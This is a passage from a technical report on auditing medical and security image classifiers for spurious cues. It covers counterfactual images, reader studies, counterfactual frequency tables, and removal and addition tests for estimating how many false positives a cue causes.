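Darker lesions were the most common difference for every classifier, and the readers noted them in most pairs. All five systems also varied the number of colours in the lesion. Both are signs that dermatologists use. But several attributes outside the lesion also changed:

| Attribute | Version in which it was more prominent | Medical relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Darker lesion | Malignant, except for ModelDerm on dermoscopic images | Recognised sign of melanoma |
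| More colours in the lesion | Usually malignant | Recognised sign of melanoma |
| Brown spots on surrounding skin | Depended on the classifier | Debatable; may indicate sun damage |
| Hair on surrounding skin | Usually benign in dermoscopic images, sometimes malignant in clinical ones | Doubtful; may indicate the part of the body |
| Skin grooves or net-like skin texture | Benign for Scanoma and ModelDerm | Doubtful; may indicate age or the part of the body |
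| Pinker surroundings | Depended on the classifier | Probably lighting or colour balance |
| Darker surrounding skin | Malignant | Could be skin tone, lighting or both |

ModelDerm's developers trained it only on clinical images, which may explain its unusual response to dermoscopic ones. Scanoma agreed most often with the dermatologists about which version looked more malignant, but other classifiers were more accurate, so this agreement is evidently not enough to make a classifier accurate.

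DeGrave and colleagues also made three kinds of saliency map and learned little from them except that the classifier might be using the lesion. Su-In Lee, who co-led the research, explains in the Allen School's *More than skin deep* (2024) that heat maps do not capture the attributes in skin pictures well, because these overlap and appear as textures and tones.

The readers can establish that hair changed, but deciding whether hair is a spurious cue is a separate step. That decision can be hard, as it is for brown spots. Established guidelines for diagnosing melanoma do not include them, but they can indicate sun exposure, which is a risk factor. DeGrave cites later evidence that sun damage is more common around melanomas than around harmless moles. An auditor who had called the spots spurious in 2023 might have recommended removing useful information.

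The origin of a cue can be equally unclear. Roxana Daneshjou, one of the researchers, suggests in Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024) that a training set might have contained many melanomas on hairy skin. That would make hair a sign of melanoma, which fits some of the results for clinical images. In the dermoscopic images, hair usually had the opposite effect, so harmless lesions would have to have been the ones more often on hairy skin. Confirming either explanation would require checking the training data.

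A panel with different kinds of expertise can help with such decisions. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023) describes a method in which a generator shows one attribute at a time and a panel discusses what it might mean. The nine-person panel in *Interdisciplinary Expertise to Advance Equitable Explainable AI* (2024) included two clinicians, a user experience researcher, two social scientists and the developers of the method. Panel members influence one another's judgments during discussion, so a panel is a poor way to count differences. It would work better after independent readers had finished, when the task is to sort cues into legitimate, spurious and undecided. For a school's gun detector, the panel could include someone who installs the cameras, who might recognise a strange glow as infrared light.

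### Two false positives

The preprint explains two false positives from Scanoma. In one, the harmless lesion was dark and irregularly pigmented, and the dermatologists on the research team said they would have taken a biopsy too. The classifier relied on the right evidence and was still wrong, so removing a spurious cue would not have helped.

In the other, the benign version had a lighter lesion and more prominent grooves or a net-like texture in the surrounding skin. The researchers therefore attribute the false alarm partly to the smooth skin in the original. DeGrave's later account mentions only the net-like texture, which shows how much a cue's name depends on who describes it. Since both the lesion and the skin changed, we can't tell whether the smooth skin was necessary for the false alarm. Lightening the lesion alone might also have cancelled it.

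This example also shows that the cue can be the absence of something. A reader who looks only for suspicious objects in a false positive will overlook smooth skin. Similarly, a gun detector that had learned to associate backpacks with harmless students could raise more alerts on students without backpacks.

### The colour test

The paired images suggested that a pinker picture looked more benign to some classifiers and more malignant to others. DeGrave and colleagues tested this directly by changing the colour of all 20,260 dermoscopic images. They converted each image to a colour system in which one number, L\*, gives the lightness and two others, u\* and v\*, give the colour. They then changed only the colour:

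(L\*, u\*, v\*) → (L\*, u\* + 20 cos θ, v\* + 20 sin θ)

The angle θ selects the tint. The researchers chose the value 20 because it made a visible but plausible change.

DeepDerm scored pinker images as more benign and Scanoma scored them as more malignant, as the paired images had suggested. DeepDerm's score fell by 0.17 on average, the largest average change for any classifier. Photographing the same mole under a different lamp could therefore make one system's answer more worrying and another's more reassuring.

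This test provides the best evidence in the audit because it used no generator and changed a single, well-defined property. It confirms that colour influences the scores, but we can't tell from an average change how many false positives a pink tint causes. To find out, we would have to remove the tint from the false positives and count how many the classifier no longer flags.

The researchers did not run similar tests for hair, skin texture or pigment patterns because they had no reliable way to change one without changing others. The evidence for those attributes is therefore weaker than the evidence for colour.

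### Skin tone, lighting and other limits

Darker surrounding skin was the second most common difference in the clinical images, and it consistently went with a malignant prediction. The classifiers may treat dark skin as a sign of melanoma, which would cause more false alarms for patients with dark skin, or they may respond to shadows or camera exposure. The generators did not separate these possibilities, and both could be true.

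The classifiers could be biased even if the second explanation is correct. Camera makers have often tuned their products for light skin, so a classifier that is sensitive to exposure could still perform worse for patients with dark skin. DeGrave and his colleagues later changed the brightness of the images to separate the two effects, but the result depended on how they changed it. Photographs of the same people under several kinds of light would be a better test. An auditor can also compare false-positive rates by skin tone to see whether one group gets more false alarms, even if the cause remains unknown.

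The dissertation lists further limits. The generators may rarely change the size of a lesion, so size could be missing from the results even if it matters. The sample contains little information about rare features such as stitches. The counts do not show whether two attributes have a combined effect. Readers can record only what they can see and describe, and classifiers sometimes use patterns that people can't see or describe. For example, a classifier can tell a person's sex from a photograph of the retina, which eye doctors find difficult. Other dermatologists might have grouped the descriptions differently.

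### Limiting the audit to false positives

This audit covered both correct and incorrect predictions. Its ranking therefore shows what moves the scores in general, and the most common cause of false positives could rank low. False positives alone may be too few to train the generator, so an auditor could train it on all available images and give the readers only pairs made from false positives. DeGrave and colleagues managed to train generators on 889 images.

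For a false positive, the readers should also compare the unsteered copy with the version that cancels the alert, still without knowing which is which. In the skin-lesion audit, they compared a benign version with a malignant version. Suppose the benign one has thick hair, the malignant one has none, and the original has an ordinary amount. That pair shows that hair affects the score, but it doesn't explain why the original raised an alert.

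The audit would have to drop the rule that every classifier must share the same pictures, because classifiers make different errors. If only 12 lesions cause a false alarm in all five systems, auditing those 12 would miss the errors specific to each system.

Once the readers name the suspected cues, the auditor compares how common each one is in the false positives and in the correctly rejected images, as with the hand held at the hip. The auditor first tests the cues that are much more common in the false positives.

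### Counterfactual Frequency tables

People need many hours to read pairs, so researchers have tried to automate the counting. Hinns and Martens (2024), in *Exposing Image Classifier Shortcuts with Counterfactual Frequency (CoF) Tables*, use a program that divides each picture into named segments, such as "rock" or "tree". It blurs, recolours or replaces one segment at a time and records whether the classifier's answer changes. For a segment name l, the frequency is:

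CoF(l) = Σₓ Σⱼ 1[label(Sₓʲ) = l and g(iₓ, Sₓʲ) ≠ cₓ]

Here iₓ is a picture, cₓ is the classifier's original answer, Sₓʲ is the picture's jth segment, and g gives the answer after the edit. The expression in square brackets counts as 1 if true and 0 if false, so the formula gives the number of times editing a segment with that name changed the answer.

The published tables convert these counts to percentages in several ways, and the choice can reverse the ranking. In one experiment, the researchers added watermarks to 10% of the horse pictures used to train a classifier that distinguishes horses from zebras. In the table covering all pictures, removing a watermark changed the classifier's answer in only 1.2% of them, compared with 5.3% for editing a tree. Trees came first in that table because they were in so many pictures. Among only the cases where the program had detected the object, editing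 a watermark changed the answer 24.5% of the time, compared with 16.3% for a tree.

An auditor of false positives needs both percentages. If the program finds a bag in 80 of 200 false alerts and editing the bag cancels 20 of them, the edit cancels 10% of all the false alerts and 25% of those with a bag. The first percentage helps the auditor decide whether a fix is worthwhile, and the second shows how strongly the classifier reacts when a bag is present. The method can store the correct label for each picture, so the auditor can easily limit the table to edits that correct an error.

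The watermark result is less impressive than its first place suggests. Banners came second at 23.8%, although nobody had planted them as a cue. Hinns and Martens also filled in the watermarks with a generator but blurred trees, rocks and most other objects, so the differences in percentages partly reflect the editing method. Control edits would have helped separate the object's effect from the edit's.

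The experiment also did not test whether the method could discover an unknown cue. The general segmentation program had 133 possible names, and "watermark" was not among them, so the researchers told another program to look for watermarks. An auditor could have done the same only if they already suspected watermarks. The experiments also edited only one segment at a time. If either the bag or the hand were enough to sustain a gun alert, editing just one would not stop the alert, and the experiments would miss both causes.

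### Counterfactual alignment

Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment*, replace the human readers with other classifiers. They make a counterfactual image with Latent Shift, the autoencoder method that Cohen had helped to develop, and submit it to classifiers that recognise named attributes, such as a smile or arched eyebrows. For each one, they calculate:

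relative change = [f₁(D(z_λ)) − f₁(D(z₀))] / [f_b(D(z_λ)) − f_b(D(z₀))]

The audited classifier is f_b and the attribute classifier is f₁. D(z₀) is the autoencoder's unsteered copy of the picture, and D(z_λ) is the altered version.

If an edit lowers a gun detector's score from 0.70 to 0.40 and a shiny-object classifier's score from 0.80 to 0.65, the relative change is −0.15 / −0.30, or 0.5. A value near 0 means the edit hardly affected the attribute classifier, and a negative value means the two scores moved in opposite directions. An ordinary correlation could be high even if the shiny-object score fell only from 0.500 to 0.494, because it measures whether two scores move together, not how far they move.

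To check the method, Cohen and colleagues planted a cue in a smile classifier by adding 0.3 times the score for arched eyebrows to its output. In their example picture, the relative change for eyebrows rose from 0.01 to 0.97, so the method clearly detected the cue. But because the eyebrow score was multiplied by 0.3, it contributed only about 29% of the fall in the classifier's output (0.3 × 0.97), and the smile contributed the rest. An auditor who read the relative change as the eyebrows' share of the fall would greatly exaggerate their role.

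The procedure suits false positives because the researchers apply it only to positive predictions and can search thousands of pictures for unusual cases. However, it needs the audited classifier's gradients and an attribute classifier for every candidate cue. The attribute classifiers may also be unreliable. If a classifier for "bent wrist" had learned to recognise dark sleeves instead, an edit that lightened a sleeve would look like evidence about wrists. Cohen and colleagues suggest using several classifiers for the same attribute, trained on different data, and having experts inspect the images.

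### Naming the changes with a vision-language model

A vision-language model takes pictures and text as input and produces text, so an auditor can show it a pair of images and ask what differs. It could describe thousands of pairs without a fixed list of objects or a separate classifier for each attribute. But such models can make mistakes that resemble the confirmation bias of human readers.

*Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) tested five models on altered pictures of familiar subjects, such as a puma with five legs. The models answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether the animal had four legs. They were always right about the original pictures, but right only 25.11% of the time on average about the altered ones, which is worse than guessing. They seem to have relied too little on the picture and answered from what they had learned about its subject.

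The test used one picture at a time and included some very unusual animals, so that figure is not an error rate for naming changes between counterfactual images. Newer models may also do better. The kind of mistake is still relevant, because many counterfactual images are ordinary scenes with one unexpected detail.

Rewording a question can also change a model's answer, even when the picture and the meaning stay the same. *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (2026) includes several examples. In one, the picture shows a woman holding a mushroom up to a girl, and rewording the caption changed the model's answer for the missing word from "nose" to "face". The researchers selected these examples, so they don't show how often this happens.

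An auditor can measure the model's error rate on the kind of pictures used in the audit by testing it on pairs with known changes and pairs with no change. If the model reports a straighter wrist in 5% of identical pairs, it would report about 50 straighter wrists in 1,000 audit pairs even if no wrist had moved. The auditor should also not tell the model which version raised the alert or that the classifier looks for guns, since either could lead it to mention hands and weapons. People should examine a random sample of the pairs before seeing the model's descriptions, because checking only the changes it reports would not reveal the ones it missed.

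## How well people find errors and hidden cues with counterfactual images

People also make mistakes when they read counterfactual images, and the risk depends on their task. A guard or doctor who sees a counterfactual image beside an alert must decide whether that one alert is false. An auditor looking through hundreds of pairs must work out whether the classifier relies on a spurious cue. Success at one task doesn't imply success at the other. For example, a guard can dismiss an alert by recognising a crisp packet without knowing why the classifier flagged it, and an auditor can discover that bent wrists raise the score without being able to tell which individual alerts are real.

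### Radiologists judging single alerts

In the 2021 paper that introduced their autoencoder method, Latent Shift, Cohen and colleagues asked two radiologists to judge a classifier's findings on 240 chest X-rays. The radiologists had 2 and 12 years' experience. The X-rays covered six conditions, with 40 for each, and half of the findings were false positives.

The radiologists saw every X-ray twice, once with three kinds of saliency map and once with an animation in which the features behind the finding gradually disappeared, plus a heat map of the changes. Each time, they rated their confidence in the classifier's prediction from 1 to 5. A useful explanation would raise confidence in correct findings and lower it in false ones.

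Compared with the saliency maps, the animations raised confidence in correct findings by 0.15 points (p = 0.01, meaning that a difference this large would be rare if the two displays worked equally well). Confidence in false positives should have fallen, but it rose by 0.04 points, which is well within chance variation (p = 0.57). A short later account, *The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023), gives separate results for the two conditions where the animations helped most:

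| Condition reported by the classifier | Change in confidence, correct findings | Change in confidence, false positives |
|---|---|---|
| All six | +0.15 | +0.04 |
| Mass | +0.25 | −0.15 |
| Atelectasis (collapse of part of a lung) | +0.23 | −0.03 |
| Average of the other four | about +0.1 | about +0.1 |

The last row can be calculated from the others because each condition had the same number of images. For those four conditions, the animations made the radiologists slightly more confident both when the classifier was right and when it was wrong, so the added confidence didn't help them tell correct predictions from errors.

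The result for masses looks better, plausibly because the classifier sometimes mistook a port (a small device implanted under the skin for giving drugs) for a mass. In the animation the port shrank, so a radiologist could see at once that the classifier had not found a mass. But the drop of 0.15 comes from only 20 images and two readers. If those ratings varied as much as the rest, chance alone would often produce a drop that large. Mass was also the best of six results, which makes it more likely that the drop is due to chance.

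One radiologist became sure that the classifier sometimes reported pneumothorax just because the patient had a chest tube. This fits the pneumothorax classifier described earlier, which did much better on patients with a drain. However, the radiologist said that the classifier struggled with pneumothorax under both displays, so the animations may not be what led to the discovery. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the images, at 224 by 224 pixels, were too coarse to show the small signs at the edge of the lung. The chest tube is a good hypothesis for a cue, and the next step would be to remove the tube from the false positives and rerun the classifier.

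### What two readers can show

The p-values are about what one would get by treating the two radiologists' ratings as 240 independent pairs for correct findings and another 240 for false positives. On that basis, the true change for false positives probably lies between −0.09 and +0.17 points, so a large benefit is unlikely for these two radiologists with these kinds of images. The interval doesn't cover other radiologists, who might read the animations quite differently, and two people are too few to estimate well how much readers vary. *Eye-Tracking as a Tool to Quantify the Effects of CAD Display* (2025), an experiment on how AI markings affect the reading of chest X-rays, lists having only three readers as a limitation for the same reason.

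The study has other limitations. The more experienced reader's initials match those of a co-author, and both readers could tell which display was the new one. Cohen and colleagues point out that some of the labels may have been wrong, so high confidence in a supposed false positive may sometimes have been correct. Every display included an explanation, so we can't tell whether the radiologists would have done better with the X-ray alone.

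Two trained specialists each saw what the classifier used for false positives 120 times, and on average they did not become more sceptical. The study is still enough to reject the common assumption that anyone who sees what the classifier used will notice when it is wrong.

### Explanations and overconfidence

Cohen and colleagues worried that the ratings reflected overconfidence. A likely cause is that the animation often looks equally convincing for true and false alarms. If a harmless shadow resembles disease, the animation removes the shadow just as it would remove disease. The radiologist is reassured to see that the classifier responded to the suspicious area, but this doesn't show whether the area is diseased. The port was different because it was easy to recognize once the animation drew attention to it.

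In *GANterfactual*, Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022) found signs of a similar effect in people without medical training. They showed 118 participants 12 chest X-rays and asked them to predict whether a classifier would report pneumonia. Participants who saw counterfactual images predicted its answers much better than those who saw either of two kinds of heat map, and they were more confident only in the predictions they got right.

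This is encouraging, but predicting the classifier's answer is easier than judging whether it is correct. The counterfactual always changed the X-ray towards the opposite answer, so if the lungs became clearer, the classifier must have reported pneumonia. Participants could work that out without understanding anything else about the classifier. Those shown counterfactuals also trusted the classifier more than those shown one of the heat maps, even though Mertes and colleagues had chosen the 12 X-rays so that it misclassified six.

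Misplaced trust also occurs with other kinds of explanation. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wagner and Schlippe (2026) surveyed 33 physicians about several kinds of explanation and found that 50% trusted false diagnoses. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites an experiment with 457 clinicians in which biased AI predictions, accompanied by explanations, lowered diagnostic accuracy by 9.1 percentage points. The explanations did not help the clinicians recognise the bias. The drop in accuracy combines the effects of the biased predictions and the explanations, so it does not show that the explanations themselves did harm.

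Some explanations help people catch errors. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) cites work by Senoner and coauthors in which experts with saliency maps were more likely to follow the AI when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. So the effect depends on the task and the display, and results with saliency maps, good or bad, can't replace a test of counterfactual images.

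### Finding planted biases in synthetic animals

The best direct evidence on the auditor's task comes from Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*. They generated pictures of two imaginary animals, Peeky and Stretchy, each made of eight blocks. An animal is a Peeky if one pair of its legs points inwards and a Stretchy if that pair points outwards.

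The researchers then planted two biases. Stretchies were more often red and Peekies more often blue when the legs were hard to tell apart, and Stretchies had rounder blocks when the legs were clear. The background colour and the animal's posture were unrelated to the answer.

The researchers changed one attribute at a time to check what the classifier had learned. Moving the legs flipped 41.7% of its decisions, changing the body colour 7.1%, changing the block shape 3.9% and changing the background 2.6%. The first three changes also moved the classifier's score in a fairly consistent direction, while changing the background moved it at random.

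They recruited 240 people online, all with academic degrees, and gave each person one of three kinds of explanation. The simplest was a grid of 50 ordinary pictures, sorted by the classifier's score into five columns from "very certain" Peeky to "very certain" Stretchy. The second consisted of counterfactual images, in rows that gradually changed one animal into the other. The third highlighted regions that matched "concepts" a program had found inside the network. Participants then said whether each of five attributes was relevant to the classifier. After excluding people whose written answers showed that they had misunderstood or not tried, the researchers had 192 participants. The table gives the percentage who answered correctly:

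| Attribute | Correct answer | Sorted grid | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | Relevant | 85.9% | 100.0% | 45.8% |
| Body colour | Relevant | 59.2% | 82.3% | 32.2% |
| Block shape | Relevant | 93.0% | 90.3% | 32.2% |
| Background | Irrelevant | 95.8% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| Posture | Irrelevant | 70.4% | 71.0% | 32.2% |
| Overall | | 80.8% | 84.5% | 32.2% |

Overall, the counterfactuals were not significantly better than the grid (p = 0.44). The grid needs no generator and no access to the classifier beyond its scores. People did worse than guessing with the concept explanations. The differences between counterfactuals and grid for legs, colour and background were statistically significant, but Sixt and colleagues had not planned those comparisons, so they are weaker evidence than the overall result.

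Counterfactuals helped people find more real cues than the grid did, but also led more of them to report false ones. Averaged over the three relevant attributes, 91% of answers were correct with counterfactuals and 79% with the grid. For the two irrelevant attributes, 75% were correct with counterfactuals and 83% with the grid. This may be a good trade-off for an auditor, since a later removal test can rule out a false cue, but only cues that someone has noticed will be tested.

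People made errors about the background because the counterfactuals changed its colour very slightly. On a scale from 0 to 1, the background colour changed by 0.045 on average, compared with 0.440 for the body colour. Of the 21 people who mentioned seeing the background change, 12 concluded that the background mattered and 9 thought the change was too small to matter. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) recommends that each counterfactual ideally change a single concept. This would prevent the mistake, but few generators can do it reliably. An auditor can at least measure the size of each change and tell readers that small side effects are normal.

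Participants also commonly expected a cue to hold in every picture. Some dismissed colour because they could see both blue Peekies and blue Stretchies, and most who reasoned this way missed the colour bias. The same reasoning would lead someone reviewing gun alerts to dismiss hand posture after finding one image with a bent wrist that raised no alert. The instructions should say that a cue only has to make an alert more likely.

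Sixt and colleagues also found in pilot studies that people judged a classifier fit for use even when they knew it was biased, so people can evidently find a cue without objecting to it. Readers should therefore report what they think the classifier uses, and the auditor should apply the criteria the parties agreed in advance for fixing or withdrawing it.

### Cues that nobody suspects

The researchers gave participants in the animal experiment a list of five attributes. This was a large advantage over an auditor, who may have to think of a cue rather than recognise it from a list. The dermatologists who read DeGrave's image pairs started without a list, which is closer to the real task, but nobody knew the right answers.

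In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers to rely strongly on a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. When they added the cue to images without it, the classifiers switched more than 85% of them to the class associated with that cue.

The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only one of the two groups knew that there might be spurious cues. Participants saw a saliency map, a ranking of influential training pictures, the results of a test for named concepts, or only the classifier's predictions.

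For a classifier with a planted cue, the median rating was 4 when people saw no explanation, whether or not they had received the warning. With saliency maps or training pictures it was 3 in both groups, which is less favourable but not a rejection. The median fell to 2 only when people had both the concept test and the warning. Users must name the concepts to test, so the test helps most when they already suspect something.

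The ratings probably understate what people noticed. In the pilots by Sixt and colleagues, users approved a classifier they knew was biased, so some of Adebayo's participants may also have seen the cue and approved the classifier anyway. But the researchers also compared the explanations by computer, and the results were little better. Saliency maps for images without the tag gave little sign that the classifier relied on tags, and maps for images with the tag often highlighted it even when the classifier ignored it. Most methods had great difficulty with the blurred background, even when it was the cue under test.

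None of these methods used counterfactual images. Counterfactuals might do better, because a saliency map can only highlight what is already in the picture, while a search that raises the score can add something new, such as the cage in the pictures of white sharks. But a reader still has to notice the new feature and understand it, and this experiment is a reason not to assume that they will. An auditor should repeat the experiment with counterfactual images and readers who have no list of cues.

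### Realistic images of the retina

Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals*, tested whether specialists could tell counterfactual images from real ones. They used the diffusion method DVCE to add or remove signs of diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Ophthalmologists and AI researchers saw two real photographs and one counterfactual, and tried to pick out the counterfactual. They succeeded 36.3% of the time, compared with 33% expected from guessing. With images from the older pixel-search method, ophthalmologists succeeded 90.4% of the time.

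In a second test, five ophthalmologists decided which images showed disease serious enough for a referral. They judged 81% of the real photographs and 78% of the counterfactuals correctly. With only 20 images of each kind, the true gap could be much larger, with accuracy on the counterfactuals as low as about 64%. The researchers had also picked counterfactuals that most people in the first test had taken for real.

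These tests suggest that the generator can draw signs of disease that doctors recognise. They can't show whether the images help anyone find a classifier's errors, because the researchers used only photographs that the classifier had judged correctly, which excluded false positives. The realism could even mislead a doctor checking an alert, because a convincing picture of the same eye without disease may make the alert seem better founded than it is.

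### Adding a sorted grid to the audit

The grid did about as well as counterfactuals on the animals, so an auditor should include it as a baseline. For a gun detector, the auditor could arrange 50 harmless frames in five columns, ordered from very low scores to confident alerts. The frames should come from similar cameras and times of day. One group of readers would see the grid and another would see the same number of pictures as counterfactual pairs, and both groups would answer the same questions.

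The comparison requires knowing which cues the classifier uses, so the auditor should run it on the test classifiers with planted cues before using either method on the deployed detector. If readers find the sticker and the bent wrist as often with the grid as with the counterfactual images, the generator hasn't helped with those cues, and the money would be better spent on more readers. Sixt and colleagues estimate that comparing one method with the grid would cost about £1,400 with participants recruited online. Specialists would cost more.

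It also helps to include a group of readers who see irrelevant or randomly chosen explanations, to show whether readers are using the content of the counterfactuals or just paying closer attention because there is more to look at. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes an experiment with 1,150 online participants in which uninformative explanations made people worse at predicting a classifier's decisions than no explanation.

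The auditor can use both methods on the deployed detector. The grid contains only real frames, so it can't introduce a generator's mistakes, but it shows only which features occur with high scores. Counterfactuals can separate features that usually occur together. The auditor can then run the removal test on any cue that readers notice with either method.

### Counterfactuals as a live check

A vendor might want to show a counterfactual beside every new alert, so that the guard or doctor can see what the classifier used before they act. The radiologist study is the closest evidence for this use, and it gives no reason to expect fewer mistakes. Half of the findings in that study were correct, whereas almost every alert in a school is false, so a small general rise in confidence would do more damage there.

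In a hypothetical set of 1,000 alerts, 10 show a real gun. Without counterfactuals, reviewers forward 9 of the 10 real alerts and 99 (10%) of the 990 false ones. If the images make reviewers slightly more willing to accept any alert, and both rates rise by 2 percentage points, reviewers will forward about 20 more false alerts and an average of 0.2 more real ones.

Speed is another obstacle. Ilanchezian and colleagues needed 5.7 minutes for a batch of five images, while Baltimore County officials cancelled the Kenwood alert within two minutes. Latent Shift is much faster, but it did not make the radiologists more sceptical.

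Anyone who still wants to use counterfactuals this way should first run a trial with the people who will review the alerts. The reviewers should see a realistic mixture of real and false alerts, with some seeing only the original frame, some a saliency map and some a counterfactual. The trial should measure how many false and real alerts each group cancels and how long each decision takes. It should not rely on ratings of how helpful the images seem, since both radiologists preferred the animations.

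Reviewers may also do better if they see reasons why the classifier might be wrong. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites experiments, not specific to images, in which such reasons reduced over-reliance on an AI's answer more than reasons in its favour. For instance, a reviewer at a school could see recent false alerts that resemble the new one, each with a note of what the object turned out to be. That display would need the same trial.

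## Measuring how many false positives a cue causes, and retesting after a fix

A suspected cue is only a hypothesis. Suppose people comparing counterfactual images of false gun alerts often saw shiny packaging disappear as the score fell. Something else the generator changed may have lowered the score, and even if the packaging mattered, the images don't show how many of the school's false alerts it caused. In the audit of skin-lesion classifiers, the researchers tested only colour directly and measured the change in scores, not the number of false alarms.

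To estimate how many false positives a cue causes, an auditor needs to know the effect of removing it from false positives, the effect of adding it to correctly rejected images, and how often it occurs in use. The cue's frequency matters as much as the size of its effect. A cue that triggers an alert in 80% of the images containing it adds fewer than two alerts a day if it appears in only two images a day, while one that raises the alert rate by half a percentage point adds 25 alerts a day if it appears in 5,000.

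### Removing the cue from false positives

The invented camera system from the start of this report processes 10,000 images a day and raises about 100 false alerts. Suppose the auditor draws 200 of its false positives at random and finds shiny packaging in 35. An image editor paints out the packaging, leaving an empty hand. When the auditor runs the deployed classifier on the 35 edited images, 30 no longer trigger an alert.

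Some of those alerts might have disappeared after any edit, because repainting softens edges and some scores were only just above the threshold. The auditor therefore makes a control edit to each of the same 35 images, using the same editor to repaint a patch of sleeve of the same size while leaving the packaging alone. This clears 4 alerts. The share of false positives attributable to the packaging is:

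attributable share = (cleared by removal − cleared by control edit) / false positives sampled = (30 − 4) / 200 = 13%

At 100 false alerts a day, that is 13 a day. Dividing by the 35 alerts with packaging instead of all 200 would give 74%, which measures how strongly those alerts depend on the packaging but not how much a fix would help.

Repainting a sleeve as a control accounts for damage done by the image editor, but an empty hand differs from a hand holding a shiny packet in more than shine. If the auditor replaces the shiny packet with a matt one of the same shape and the alert disappears, the shine is the more likely cause. If the alert remains with the matt packet but disappears with the empty hand, the classifier is probably responding to the packet's shape or to the way the fingers close around it. The auditor should also redraw the shiny packet as another shiny packet, because editing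 damage to a hand may affect a gun detector more than damage to a sleeve.

Attributable shares for different cues may not add up to 100%. If an alert requires both the packaging and a bent wrist, removing either cue clears it, so it counts under both. An alert that either cue can sustain alone counts under neither, because it remains when only one is removed. Suppose there are 200 false positives and, after subtracting the controls, removing the packaging clears 26, straightening the wrist clears 40, and doing both clears 50. The two cues together then account for 25% of the false positives, rather than the 33% obtained by adding their separate shares.

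### Adding the cue to correctly rejected images

The addition test can show whether the packaging creates new false positives because, unlike the removal test, it starts from images that did not raise an alert. The auditor takes 1,000 correctly rejected images and has the editor put a shiny packet in someone's hand. This edit causes 30 alerts, and a control edit of the same size causes 4, so the packaging raises the alert rate by 2.6 percentage points.

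If packaging appears in 500 of the 10,000 daily images, the predicted number of false alerts is:

500 × 0.026 = 13 a day

This matches the result of the removal test. The auditor should take the figure of 500 from a random sample of all images, since packaging may be much more common in the false positives. The 1,000 rejected images should resemble those in which packaging really occurs. A packet added to a picture of an empty corridor would float in the air, and the classifier's response would be weak evidence of how it treats images of students eating crisps.

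The two estimates won't always agree. Suppose the removal test still gives 13 alerts a day but the addition test predicts only 3. The packaging may raise an alert only in combination with something else in the false positives, such as a hand at the hip. The auditor can check this by adding packaging only to rejected images with that pose. Alternatively, the added packets may look less like real ones, or the removal edit may have removed part of the hand along with the packet.

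Packaging appears in 35 of the 200 sampled false positives, so it can cause at most about 17.5 of the 100 daily false alerts. If the addition test predicts 40 a day, that estimate is too high. The editor may be drawing larger or brighter packets than students carry, or the auditor may have overestimated how common packaging is.

### Calculating a confidence interval

A different sample of 200 false positives would have given a somewhat different share, so the auditor should report a range. Each image receives both the removal edit and the control edit, which makes the results paired. Only images on which the two edits had different effects contribute to the difference. Let b be the number of alerts cleared by removal alone, c the number cleared by the control alone, and n the sample size. An approximate 95% confidence interval is:

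(b − c)/n ± 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

Suppose three of the four alerts cleared by the control also disappeared after removal. Then b is 27, c is 1 and n is 200. The 165 images without packaging stay in the sample but add nothing to b or c. The interval is 13% ± 4.9 points, or about 8% to 18%.

That range matters if the auditor and the operator agreed beforehand to retrain the classifier when one cue causes more than 10% of its false positives. The best estimate exceeds 10%, but the true share could be below it. With four times as many images and the same proportions, the interval would shrink to about 10.6% to 15.4%, and the case for retraining would be clear because the whole interval would be above 10%.

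The same formula works for the addition test, with b and c counting the alerts that each edit creates. If two of the 1,000 images raise an alert after both edits, b is 28 and c is 2, and the effect lies between about 1.5 and 3.7 percentage points. If exactly 500 images a day contain packaging, the cue causes 8 to 18 false alerts a day. But if the auditor estimated the 500 by finding packaging in 20 of 400 random images, the uncertainty in that estimate widens the range to about 5 to 21.

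Like the earlier sample-size formula, this one assumes that the images are independent. It is also unreliable when b and c are very small, so an exact method is better then. The interval covers only sampling error. If the editor removes the wrist along with the packet every time, a larger sample will narrow the interval but won't correct the error this causes.

### Removing pacemakers and chest drains

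Editing hundreds of images by hand is slow, and some cues are hard to paint out convincingly. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, by Weng, Pegios and colleagues, uses a diffusion method, FastDiME, to remove or add cues such as pacemakers. An earlier comparison found that few of FastDiME's flips carried over to a second model when the audited classifier steered the images. In this paper's tests, a separate classifier that recognises the cue steers them, so the image gains or loses a pacemaker regardless of how this affects the audited classifier.

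As in DVCE, each steering step needs a clean version of the noisy picture. The older method, DiME, produces one by running the rest of the denoising process every time. FastDiME estimates it in a single calculation:

clean estimate = (noisy image − √(1 − ᾱ) × predicted noise) / √ᾱ

Here ᾱ is a number that falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise increases. The estimate is blurry at first but sharpens as the noise decreases. Using this estimate reduced the time for 1,000 pictures of faces from about 12 hours to 46 minutes. In the later steps, FastDiME also compares the estimate with the original and restores the areas that have hardly changed, which confines the edit to a small part of the picture.

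To test the procedure, Weng and colleagues trained three classifiers for each task. For the first, every diseased training image contained the cue and no healthy one did. For the second, the shares were 75% and 25%, and for the third they were both 50%, so the cue was useless for predicting disease. The researchers then removed the cue from test images that had it and added it to those that did not. The table gives the average changes in the classifier's score, on a scale from 0 to 1:

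| Task and cue | Diseased training images with the cue | Fall after removal | Rise after addition | Average change, ignoring direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart, pacemaker | 100% | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| | 75% | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| | 50% | −0.01 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Pneumothorax, chest drain | 100% | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
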